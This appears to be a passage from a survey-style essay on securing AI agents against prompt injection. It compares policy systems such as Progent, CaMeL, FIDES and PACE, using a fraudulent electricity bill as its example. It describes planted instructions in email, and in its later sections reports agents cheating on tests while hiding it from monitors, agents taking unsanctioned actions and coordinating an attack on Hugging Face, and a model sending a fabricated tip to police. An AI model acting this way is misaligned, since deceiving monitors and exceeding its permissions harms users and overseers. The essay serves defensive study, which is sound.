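Progent tested having the model write a policy from the user's request alone, before reading anything else, and then keeping that policy fixed. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from the initial policy, and later changes to it added little.

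The reported 1.0% is also limited evidence about monotonic confinement. To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every proposed addition. The solver could then detect an expansion but not stop it, so the result mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote and revised the rules. They also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, arguing that an attacker who controls the information could falsify it and that even a person couldn't tell.

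AgentDojo's attack texts never change, so a defence can learn to recognise them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with a model that rewrites each attack after learning only whether the last attempt worked. One filter stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on that agent, and of these only Progent also held up against the rewritten attacks. This is good independent support for restricting tool calls, although the result again comes from an old model.

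In the Context Space tests, no attack succeeded in AgentDojo's banking tasks, but the protection reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from about 60% to 41%. In the Slack tasks, the share fell from 65% to 18%. Gong and colleagues explain that they had classed email and web pages as untrusted, so the system stopped whenever an action depended on them. Their test also ended a task at the first refusal, whereas a real system could ask the user and continue. On two other benchmarks, for command-line and phone agents, the loss was under 5%. The paper reports that more than 99% of attacks were blocked, averaged across all three benchmarks. For the command-line and phone benchmarks, the researchers created the attacks by pairing requests with actions that didn't match them.

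The researchers compared Conseca with static policies on only 20 tasks, which they wrote themselves. The agent completed none of the tasks under a policy that blocked every change to files or mail. Under a policy that allowed everything except deletion, it completed 12.2 on average, about the same as with Conseca. Conseca and this more permissive policy differed when the researchers planted an email telling its reader to forward all mail about urgent security vulnerabilities. With no policy, the agent forwarded such mail even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task but one.

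The absence of harmful actions is weak evidence by itself that intent certificates work, because the system also completed no legitimate task without review. In 67 of the 108 legitimate trials, the model produced a malformed tool call. Zhu and Wang also never ran the real models through the gateway without certificates. In a separate test with scripted agents, the gateway's older safeguards had already prevented every harmful action, with or without certificates. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of the certificates, and they describe the current configuration as having low autonomous utility.

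### Vague requests

A task policy depends on what the user asked for, and users are often imprecise. Ma and colleagues sort requests into three kinds. In the first, the user states both the action and its details, as in "pay €84 to this account". In the second, the user states the action but leaves the agent to read the details from a document, as with the electricity bill. In the third, the user names no action and asks the agent to do whatever an email says. Attacks succeeded much more often with the third kind. Ma and colleagues also observe that people usually delegate the details, since typing them out removes much of the reason for having an agent.

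Conseca allowed the planted forwarding instruction in only one task, "perform the tasks in urgent emails". This hardly counts as a malfunction, since the user had let the emails' senders decide what to do, and the policy permitted what the user had asked for. Tsai and Bagdasarian list this among the fundamental limits of their approach, because a model that isn't allowed to read a manager's email can't predict what that email will require. They suggest asking the user, or cleaning up tool results until they are safe enough to treat as trusted context.

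Zhu and Wang propose splitting the task. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records, show them and delete the one the user approves, the first certificate permits only searching and reading. After the user picks a record, the gateway issues a second certificate that permits deletion. An electricity payment could work the same way, with one certificate for finding the bill and another for paying it once the user has confirmed the payee and amount. This protects users to the extent that they check what they are confirming.

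### Tasks that change midway

In *Progent*'s running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs more tools. One of the recent messages then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The legitimate need and the attack both arrive by email, and both appear as requests for more permissions.

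*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's mechanism for updating policies may relax the restrictions when tool results contain hostile text. The current version of Progent addresses this with the solver. A manipulated model can propose any update, but additional permissions have no effect until someone approves them. Shi and colleagues also planted text that told the policy-writing model to allow all tools. Attack success rose only marginally, even when every addition was approved automatically.

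They report that 6% of policy updates needed approval, and conclude that the burden on users is low. That may be right, but how often a user would see a question also depends on how many updates a task involves. Refusing all additions automatically gave the best security of the automatic settings, but it would stop the agent in the to-do example before it could write the summary.

### Wrongly derived policies

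Zhu and Wang asked the same three models to turn 55 requests each into certificates. The models identified the general kind of action in 73% to 85% of cases, but got the exact resources right in only 18% to 58%. This matters for payments because a model can identify the right kind of action and still get the record or amount wrong.

In 24 of the 40 unsafe drafts, the agent proposed a larger amount than the user had asked for, and the certificate either omitted the limit or stated it too weakly to enforce. In the other 16, text planted in a tool's description led the agent to disguise a deletion as the creation of a record. None of the 40 took effect, but Zhu and Wang count them as failures because a misleading draft takes up a reviewer's time and may win approval.

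Their remedy is a stricter program that converts the model's loose labels into standard fields and rejects certificates without firm limits. Applied afterwards to the recorded trials, it would have rejected all 40 unsafe drafts, but it would also have reduced the number of legitimate drafts from 36 to 15. They warn that the rules may fit these failures too closely, because they wrote the rules after studying them.

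Gong and colleagues respond to the same worry by arguing that their intent-selecting model has less room for error because it chooses from a short list instead of writing freely, and that a wrong choice will usually cause a refusal. They compare demanding perfect prepared policies to demanding software without bugs, and propose collecting refusals and complaints from users to revise the shared policies. This seems reasonable for common tasks, where errors come to light quickly, but an error in the policy for a rare task may not be reported until after money has been lost.

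Conseca attaches a written reason to every rule so that people can audit it. The paper's sample policy for replying to urgent work email shows why they would need to. The stated reason is that the recipient must be on the work email list, but the rule accepts any address containing "@work.com". Tsai and Bagdasarian leave it to experts, or perhaps automated checks, to confirm that rules and reasons agree.

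Some errors may be impossible for any reviewer to catch. On a second benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could distinguish the two without knowing beforehand which tools to trust.

### The €84 payment

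A good task policy for the electricity bill would permit reading mail and making one payment of at most €100 to this supplier. It would block a €900 transfer. It would also block forwarding the user's bank statements, even if the email contained a planted instruction to do so, because paying a bill doesn't require forwarding mail.

But the user's request states none of these limits, so a system that refuses to learn from the email has to ask the user or look at earlier payments. Ma and colleagues count transaction records among the places where an attacker can plant text, so the payment history also requires care. The bank's own fields for amount and account number are safer to use than the free-text message that came with a payment.

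Like a static list of payees, the policy stops the fraud only if it includes an account number from an earlier payment, not just the supplier's name. The Context Space system would probably stop and ask the user if email were classed as untrusted, as it was in the system's AgentDojo test. It would ask the same question about a genuine bill.

Progent's updates can even help the fraudster. Suppose the first policy allows one payment of up to €100 to any account. After the agent reads the email, the model proposes restricting the payment to the account number in it. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies the change without asking for approval. The policy now allows a payment to the fraudster but not to the electricity company. If the first policy had allowed no payments, the same proposal would have counted as an addition and required approval. But the user would have had little basis for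 judging an unfamiliar account number. The researchers reached an attack success rate of zero when they reviewed Progent's policies by hand, but they assumed that the user would reject a malicious address.

Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, and Zhu and Wang concede that changed details inside a permitted action call for a record of where those details came from. To refuse the €84 payment, the system would need a record showing that the account number came from the email.

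## How can authorization depend on what the agent has already read and done?

An agent's state is the record of what it has read and done so far in a task, including where it got the account number. When permissions depend on state, a system may refuse a call it would have allowed a minute earlier, even though nobody has edited the permissions.

### Rights that change with use

In 1989 Brewer and Nash described such a rule, the Chinese Wall policy, for firms that advise competing companies. A consultant may start with any client's files. Once she opens one oil company's files, she can't open a rival's, but she can still open a bank's. A fixed list of permissions can't express this rule, because she may read either oil company's files but not both.

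*The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) proposed a broader framework called usage control to address a weakness of ordinary access control. Ordinarily, the system checks a right before access begins, and the right then stays valid for repeated use until someone revokes it. Usage control lets the system keep checking during access and end it when a condition fails. It also lets each use change the facts that later decisions depend on, as when buying an e-book reduces the buyer's balance.

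This provides the running total that a fixed cap on each payment lacks. The payment server must deduct the first €84 before it checks the next request, or two requests arriving at the same time could both pass.

The payment server can easily keep a running total because it handles every payment. Tracking what the agent has read is harder because the text goes into a language model, and nobody can see exactly which parts shaped the next tool call.

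### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, combines the labels whenever the agent combines the data, and checks them before the agent acts. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. An integrity label depends on the data's provenance and marks it as trusted or untrusted. The rules for combining them are strict:

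- Only people who may read every ingredient may read the result. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.
- The result is trusted only if every ingredient is trusted.

The system can then enforce two policies. A call with real consequences may go ahead only if everything that led to it is trusted. A call that sends data out may go ahead only if everyone who will see the data is a permitted reader. With the second policy alone, planted text could still steer the agent but couldn't make it send private data to someone who isn't permitted to read it.

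Take an agent that may read the user's bank statements and may also request web pages. Each permission is reasonable by itself. Suppose the user asks for a cheaper electricity tariff:

1. The user's request is trusted and contains nothing secret, so the agent starts without restrictions.
2. The agent reads a statement that only the user and the bank may see. From now on, everything the model writes carries that restriction.
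3. The agent proposes to request a page from a price-comparison site. A web address can contain text, and the site's operator receives it. The operator isn't a permitted reader of the statement, so the system refuses the request.

If the agent visits the site first and then reads the statement, the system allows both steps. But the model has now read untrusted text, so the system refuses any payment the model later proposes.

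The refusal in the last step may be unnecessary, since the web address may contain nothing from the statement. Costa and colleagues have no precise way to trace influence through a language model, so they give each output the combined label of everything in the model's context, and restrictions accumulate as the task goes on. A similar problem arose under a rule that Clark Weissman introduced in 1969, which made a dictionary secret if someone consulted it while writing a secret report. Costa and colleagues mention a possible remedy, which is to work out which messages influenced an answer and generate it again from those alone.

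### CaMeL

Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce the problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tools. A separate model with no tools reads that text instead.

CaMeL comes from Google DeepMind. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works, and for the electricity bill the steps would be these:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request but none of the mail. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the bill, extract the account number and the amount, make the payment.
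2. An interpreter, the software that executes the plan, calls the mail tool.
3. A quarantined model reads the email and returns the account number and the amount in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter stores each value together with its sources and its permitted readers.
5. Before the payment, a policy written as ordinary code examines the call, its arguments and their stored history. It returns allow or deny, with a reason.

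If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statements, the system doesn't follow it, because the privileged model never sees the instruction and the plan has no such step. The email can still change the values the plan uses, so separating the two models doesn't stop it from supplying the fraudster's account number. Protecting the user's money therefore depends on the policy that checks the payment.

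*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) is more cautious about the guarantee, because even restricted Python has features, such as variables whose type can change, that make it hard to establish in advance how information will flow. It also notes one advantage over a sandbox, which is that CaMeL can block an email based on where its contents came from.

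CaMeL applies its policies only as the plan runs, so a plan may run many steps before reaching one the policy forbids. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the plan runs. Their software converts the plan into a diagram of every state it could reach, and a program called a model checker searches the diagram exhaustively for a path that breaks a rule. One of their sample rules forbids any transfer whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. If the checker finds a path that breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of it and can repair the plan. The check works without opening any mail, so it can't tell whether the account number in the email is correct.

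A complete plan is also harder to write when the agent operates a screen, because the screen's contents aren't known in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design by using a plan with many branches. A quarantined model describes each screenshot, the description determines which branch the agent follows, and a verifier aborts the task if it detects signs of an attack.

### FIDES

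FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model choose one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. It hides data only when showing them would make the model's context less trusted:

1. The mail tool returns the bill with a label on each field. The sender's address may count as trusted if the mail servers have authenticated it, but the body doesn't.
2. FIDES stores the body in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model has still read nothing untrusted.
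3. The model asks an isolated second model to extract the account number and the amount. The answers go into new variables, which inherit the untrusted label.
4. The model proposes a payment and gives the names of these variables as arguments. FIDES replaces the names with the values.
5. A policy engine checks the labels. If it blocks the call, it tells the model, which can try another way.

Sometimes the model can't choose its next step without learning something from the hidden text. For example, if the user wants a calendar entry added only when a recent email requests a meeting, the model has to know whether one does. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no. Costa and colleagues argue that one such answer is very unlikely to carry a planted instruction, so a policy may accept it. That seems right for instructions, but an attacker can still send a false meeting request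 and get a truthful "yes".

Whether the electricity bill payment goes through depends on the policy. Costa and colleagues work through their examples with a lenient policy, which checks only whether trusted material led the model to choose the call. The user asked for a payment, so the call passes with the fraudster's number inside it. They note that a stricter policy could also require trusted arguments. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a later system, Agent-Sentry, that tracks whether untrusted sources have influenced sensitive arguments.

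### What the checks prevented, and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using planted instructions written by an attacker who knows the agent's tools. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either agent, so the main benefit of FIDES is a better chance of finishing the user's task when the checks are on. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

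| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, calendar and files | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The losses in banking are large because many of the tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow what it says. In 43.8% of banking tasks, the right sequence of calls depends on data the agent must first read, compared with 5% of mail, calendar and file tasks. Many of the refusals are therefore intended. Travel is the exception in the table because the policies let many travel tools run even after the agent has read untrusted text, so hiding the text confused GPT-4o without any benefit.

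OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, handled the variables better. With it, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks rose from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. A better model can't recover the tasks that the policy is meant to refuse, though it may be able to find another route. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, a planner that knows the policies in advance. It completed more tasks and relied less on human oversight than earlier planners that worked under the same policies without knowing them.

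The finding of zero successful attacks is narrow. Costa and colleagues say their policies don't check tool arguments, so the test couldn't show whether FIDES would stop a payment to a changed account number. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but the researchers dismissed them after inspecting them by hand. The kinds of result they dismissed included attacks that altered a text without redirecting the agent, and the fraudulent bill also alters a detail without redirecting the agent.

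The labels were also unusually good, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This gives a clean test of the mechanism, but someone labeling a real mailbox doesn't know which fields the next attack will use.

A decision can comply with a policy based on these labels and still be poorly founded, as one banking task shows. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent never read the transactions' descriptions, which were hidden because they were labeled untrusted. It saw one large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because the agent had used only trusted data.

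### Where labels get lost

FIDES controls data that pass directly into a call, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent reads a medical letter and then visits a heart clinic's website rather than a skin clinic's, someone who can see its traffic learns something about the letter, even if the request contains none of its words. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent this, because the agent would then lose nearly every tool that has visible effects after reading anything secret.

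A label can also be lost when text changes form. In ordinary programs, engineers can follow a value from one variable to the next. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that agents paraphrase, summarise and translate what they read, and may store it in memory and act on it in a later session. The paper's tool, NeuroTaint, reconstructs these connections from records after the event, which helps an investigator but is too late to stop a payment. Account numbers are easier to trace because the agent has to copy them exactly, so a program can search earlier messages for the same digits.

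*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) presents FlowSeal, a system that can detect private information in outgoing text even when it has been reworded. FlowSeal keeps a register of private records and the people who may receive each one, and tracks which records the agent has encountered. When the agent calls any tool that writes or shares data, a checker compares the outgoing text with all of those records. Because the checker works from a prompt, it brings back some of the uncertainty that fixed rules avoid.

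Labels are also easy to lose between agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) finds that protecting every agent in a group with CaMeL doesn't protect the group, because planted text that one agent reads can influence another agent's plan. CaMeL assumes that the request an agent receives is trustworthy, which may be false when the request comes from a second agent that has read a stranger's email.

### A score in place of labels

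A label check gives a yes or no. The survey of agent security by Shi and colleagues proposes a number instead. Because no procedure can establish in advance that an agent is safe, they argue, a system should weigh trust against risk at each action. Their Belief-Intention-Permission framework separates what the agent believes, what it plans to do and what the system permits, and it combines them in a ratio:

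safety margin ratio = (trust in the beliefs × trust in the plan) ÷ risk of the action

Trust in the beliefs is the product of three scores, for how reliable the source is, how certain the model is, and whether the model reaches the same conclusion when it reasons several times. Trust in the plan is the product of a score for the tool and a score for the safety of what the tool may return. Risk is the highest of three scores, for the sensitivity of the data, the difficulty of undoing the action, and how far the damage could spread. The action goes ahead if the ratio of trust to risk reaches an upper threshold. If the ratio is below a lower threshold, the system blocks the action, and if it is between the two, the user decides.

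Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a December 2025 incident reported by the news outlet 36Kr. The Doubao AI Phone has an agent built into its system software that can tap the screen for the user. Users asked the agent to grab tickets and flash-sale offers. In the survey's reconstruction, it tapped every 50 milliseconds, and services such as WeChat and Alipay took the users for bots and froze their accounts. The phone's permission check covered only whether the agent was allowed to tap.

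The survey gives the user's clear instruction a trust of 1.0, the agent's aim 0.9 and the inhuman tapping 0.2. It sets the risk at 0.9, because the apps handle money, and the threshold at 1.2:

(1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2) ÷ 0.9 = 0.2

Since 0.2 is far below 1.2, the system would have blocked the tapping. It would also have blocked any other action with the same risk of 0.9, because trust can't exceed 1 and the highest possible ratio is therefore 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. The survey proposes that the agent could continue if it added random delays to tap more like a person. But even if that raised the score for tapping from 0.2 to a perfect 1.0, the ratio would be only 1.0. With a threshold of 1.2, the dynamic score acts as a static prohibition on every action with a risk above 0.83, whatever the agent has read or done.

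The survey's other worked case has the same flaw. An agent reads an advertisement containing a hidden instruction to transfer money. The risk is 1.0 and the threshold is 1.5, so even a transfer that the user had typed out and confirmed would fail. The ratio is 0.027, which should mean refusal under the framework's definition, but the system in the example asks the user whether to proceed.

Different numbers would fix the arithmetic, but someone would have to justify them. Shi and colleagues suggest possible sources, such as the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, or benchmarks that test how consistently models use a tool, but they don't give a formula that turns a 50-millisecond interval into 0.2. The factors used in the cases also differ from those in the definition. The Doubao calculation includes a separate term for the agent's "scheme" that the definition lacks. It also uses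 the 0.9 score for how well the task fits the user's habits, although the definition says that score measures trust in the tool's origin.

Multiplying the scores is also a problem because it treats each one as separate evidence. An ambiguous email could lower both the model's certainty and its consistency, and the product would count one cause twice. Each extra score below 1 also lowers the product, so five scores of 0.9 give a trust of only 0.59. A well-made fraud, however, can keep most of the scores high. The altered electricity bill is clear, so the model will be certain of the account number and read it the same way every time. Only the score for the source would fall, and it would fall just as far for a genuine bill, which also arrives by email.

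Shi and colleagues present the framework as a way to organise research, not as a finished design, and they haven't tested it in a working system. It is useful as a list of things worth knowing before an action. A label check has the practical advantage that a reviewer can see which fact caused the refusal.

### Changes between the check and the action

An authorization check only covers the state of the system when the check runs. For example, an agent might ask to pay "the account in the file bill.txt". The gateway opens the file, finds a known account number and approves the payment. If another program changes the number before the payment tool opens the file, the money goes to an account that the gateway never checked.

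*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by freezing each call before checking it. The system stores every argument either as a value or as a reference to one numbered version of a resource, and the later stages use only this copy. If a resource has no versions and can't be copied, the system refuses the call. Two counters, one for the agent's history and one for the rules and grants, record whether anything has changed in the meantime, so the system can recognise an approval based on an earlier state.

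They also explain why a check has to come this late. A downloadable skill might have code that always sends an email and written instructions that tell the model what to put in it. Two versions could have identical code, but one tells the model to use a fixed template and the other tells it to include a password it has seen. If a reviewer can't tell the safe version from the leaking one using the evidence available before installation, the only sound decision is to keep checking both when they run.

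Like intent certificates, the rights in PACE come from the user's authenticated request and expire after a time. Each right also has a budget, so it can run out during the task, much as Park and Sandhu proposed. When the user withdraws a right, the counter for rules and grants advances, and the system has to judge the next call under the new rules. Withdrawing a right can't reverse a completed transfer, and it may leave a task half done, for instance if the agent has cancelled the old electricity contract but not yet signed the new one. If the agent has already received a token from another organisation, that organisation must also learn of the change.

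On eight benchmarks with models from three families, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14, while completing at most three percentage points fewer tasks than an undefended agent. Li and colleagues attribute most of the security gain to checking a call's effects against the user's request, rather than to tracing where its data came from. Their mathematical guarantee covers a stricter version of PACE than the one they tested. The tested version can reinstate a call that the tracing had blocked, and can send a repaired call without checking it again. The results support combining the two checks, but they are weak evidence for tracing alone.

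### The account number on the bill

For the electricity bill, the most useful policy lets the system take the amount from the email if it is under €100, but requires the account number in the email to match the payee that the user has saved for this supplier. The system pays the saved number if the two match and stops the payment otherwise.

The sample rule by Nikolaou and colleagues would be too strict here because the €84 amount also comes from the email, so the rule would block every genuine bill. Unlike a plain list of permitted accounts, a policy based on provenance can also accept a new account number if the user typed it into the request.

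Comparing a bill with the saved payee prevents fraud only if the saved payee is correct. Suppose the fraudster writes in March that the electricity company has changed its bank, and the agent updates the payee. In April the false bill matches the saved account number and the payment goes through. To prevent this, the system must either keep the label "from an email" on the payee record after the March task ends or accept changes to saved payees only from the user.

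## Can an agent's intentions be verified?

Checking the bill against a saved payee stops the fraudulent €84 payment without anyone asking why the agent proposed it. If a human clerk sent a customer's money to a stranger, her employer would want to know whether she was fooled, careless or part of the fraud, because the answer decides whether she keeps her access to the accounts. Some researchers want to know the same kind of thing about an agent before it sends any money.

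### Four meanings of "intent"

Writers on agent security use "intent" for at least four things, and evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of another. Suppose the agent reads the altered bill, calls the payment tool, and adds a note falsely saying that it compared the account number with last month's payment.

| Meaning | In this call |
|---|---|
| The user's intent: what the principal wants done | Pay the electricity company what the user owes it |
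| The declared reason: what the agent gives as its purpose | Pay an account that matches last month's payment |
| The inferred intention: what an observer attributes to the agent | Steal money for a hijacker, in the view of a bank analyst who notices the unfamiliar account |
| The agent's intention: the aim that drives the action | Get the task marked as complete in as few steps as possible |

The analyst is wrong about the agent, although she is right to be suspicious of the payment.

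The agent's own aim is the hardest of these to define, because nobody writes it into the language model as a line of code. One workable definition of an aim is whatever best predicts how the agent's actions would change if the circumstances changed. Agents with different aims could make the same payment. One that aims to pay the supplier would look up the old account number whenever it easily could, while one that aims to have the task marked as complete would look it up only if someone checked.

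When the industry talks about verifying intent, it often means only the user's intent. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports a conference talk by Dominic Forrest of iProov, an identity company. He was concerned about agents that have a valid passkey (a cryptographic login) but whose specific intent nobody has verified, and he described this as a scoping problem. Proof that a person approved a particular purchase would help a great deal with scoping, but it would not show what the agent itself is trying to achieve.

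### The argument from the halting problem

Shi and colleagues, whose survey proposed the Belief-Intention-Permission framework, argue that nobody can settle in advance whether an agent will stay within its permissions. Their proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can take any program and any input and always determine correctly whether the program will finish. The survey extends this to agents by contradiction:

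1. Suppose a perfect verifier exists. Given any agent and a fixed set of permissions, it correctly reports whether the agent could ever generate an action that violates them.
2. Take any program M and any input w. Build an agent whose instructions are to ignore all other instructions, simulate M on w, and delete the whole system if and only if M finishes.
3. Submit this agent to the verifier. The answer "unsafe" means that M finishes, and "safe" means that it never does.
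4. The verifier would therefore solve the halting problem for every program. Since that is impossible, the verifier can't exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is the more general result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. Shi and colleagues apply it to prompt injection. A perfect filter would have to decide whether any given text makes the agent depart from its intended behaviour, which they count as a non-trivial property.

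A related objection to permissions that take context into account is that the system checks only the next step, and a harmless command that lists files may prepare for one that deletes them. To foresee the deletion, the system would have to simulate the rest of the run, which again raises the halting problem.

The proof works for idealised agents with unlimited time and memory, but it doesn't support the survey's conclusion that static access control is "structurally incapable" of governing agents. The theorem shows that no single procedure can judge every agent correctly, but many particular agents are easy to judge. For example, an agent with no way to make payments will never make one. A verifier can also avoid the contradiction if it is allowed to answer "don't know" and reject whatever it can't prove safe, much as a model checker can reject a plan before it runs.

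Real agents also have limits. If the operator allows at most 50 tool calls, each with a time limit, the agent always stops and the question becomes decidable in principle, though testing every possible email would still be infeasible. Rice's theorem applies equally to the languages used to write payroll programs, yet companies have governed those programs with access controls for decades. Agents are harder to govern mainly because strangers can influence them through the text they read.

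### What a monitor can still enforce

The larger gap in the argument is that preventing an action doesn't require predicting it. Suppose the agent in step 2 can reach the delete function only through a gateway that always refuses. If M finishes, the agent requests the deletion and the gateway blocks it, so nobody needs to know in advance whether M will finish. The system survives, although the agent still fails the survey's definition of safety, which concerns the actions that an agent generates.

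Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what this kind of monitor can enforce. His monitor observes a program's steps one at a time and stops the program before a step that would break the policy. He showed that any policy it can enforce must meet three conditions:

- The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- If the beginning of a run, τ, breaks the policy, then every longer run that starts with τ also breaks it.
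- If a run breaks the policy, it has already done so after some finite number of steps.

Policies of this kind are called safety properties, because they require that something bad never happens. "Never pay out more than €100 in total" is a safety property, but "pay the bill eventually" isn't, because however long the agent has waited, it might still pay later. Information flow fails the first condition, because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the message would have been if the secret had been different. CaMeL and FIDES therefore use labels to enforce a stricter rule that a monitor can check, which is partly why they also block harmless calls.

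An agent's intentions cannot be verified from its calls alone. If a loyal agent and a disloyal one make exactly the same calls with the same data, a monitor that sees only the calls must treat them alike. An agent can therefore do harm through permitted actions even when the monitor blocks every forbidden one. This problem remains unsolved.

The opinion article *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times across several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, such as trying to get malicious code into a public software project. They didn't have to escape from the test environment to do this. Bhushan's explanation is that the agents were able to do more than the evaluators intended.

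Narrower permissions would have helped there, but an agent needs some latitude to be of much use. People therefore look for evidence of what an agent is trying to do with that latitude.

### Declared purpose

The simplest evidence of an agent's intentions is its own statement. For example, a payment request might include a purpose field where the agent writes "electricity, October". The same model chooses the payment and writes the purpose, so whatever leads it to make a wrong payment can also lead it to state a false purpose. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an opinion article by the co-founder of a security company, advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and to rely on logs created by the system that receives the request.

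A declared purpose is more useful when another system can check the agent's actions against it. For example, a gateway can refuse a payment to a casino if the declared purpose is "electricity". Shi and colleagues go further and propose "proofs of intent", which require an agent to submit code or a consistent record of its reasoning for audit before it acts. They describe this as a shift from trusting the agent's alignment to verifying its output, and they acknowledge that no standard language for such proofs exists.

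The name somewhat overstates what can be proved. A proof about code can show that a plan follows a stated rule. For the fraudulent bill, the agent could correctly prove that it will make exactly one payment, for less than €100, to the account on the bill.

### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. An observer can look there for signs of the model's aim, but those signs are reliable only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what drove the answer. Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing something in the prompt, seeing whether the answer changes, and, if it does, checking whether the reasoning mentions the change.

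*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. In one version of the test, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models shifted towards A on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it. This bias and similar ones reduced accuracy by as much as 36% on 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

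Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that did. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and selected the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. One hint told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the answer. Claude acknowledged using that hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. Someone who authorizes an agent would want to see this kind of reason.

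The researchers also trained a model to solve harder problems, to see whether its reasoning would become more faithful as the model came to depend on it. Faithfulness improved at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

Written reasoning is still of some use despite these results. When a hint gives away the answer, a model can easily use it without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment in 2025 with hints that required a difficult calculation, and found that models almost always showed their use of the hint in their reasoning. An agent planning a complicated fraud would probably also need to write out some of the plan, but an agent could skip a single check without writing anything.

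An agent's reasoning can also help an observer predict misconduct even when the reasoning is incomplete, a property known as monitorability. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They used a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model detected 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions and final output.

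But when the researchers trained the first model to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag, it learned, under strong enough pressure, to cheat without revealing its plan. Reasoning is therefore better evidence of a model's intentions when nobody has trained the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. A bank that receives a request from an unfamiliar agent can't know whether the agent has had such training.

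Investigators can also read an agent's reasoning after an incident to infer what it was trying to do. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had set up an unauthorized communication channel, and that around 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had discovered working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information. Knowing why they attacked would help in designing the next evaluation, but Hugging Face's systems would have needed to deny them access regardless of motive.

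### Past behaviour

A long record of correct payments is good evidence about similar payments. If an agent has made 1,000 payments without an error, and those are a random sample of the payments it will make in future, its error rate is probably below 3 in 1,000 (the 95% upper bound after n payments with no errors is about 3/n). But this bound doesn't cover attempted fraud, because a fraudster looks for the kind of bill that the agent has never handled.

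The agent may also have changed. According to the Biometric Update report, the Kantara Initiative, an industry body, warns of "identity drift", where an agent's capabilities change but its level of trust stays the same. For example, the operator may have installed a new model under the old name. Agents can also be copied in large numbers, so a good record may belong to a copy with different instructions or a different memory.

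An agent's clean record may mean only that nobody has noticed a failure. According to TechRadar, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and that nobody detected it for 72 days.

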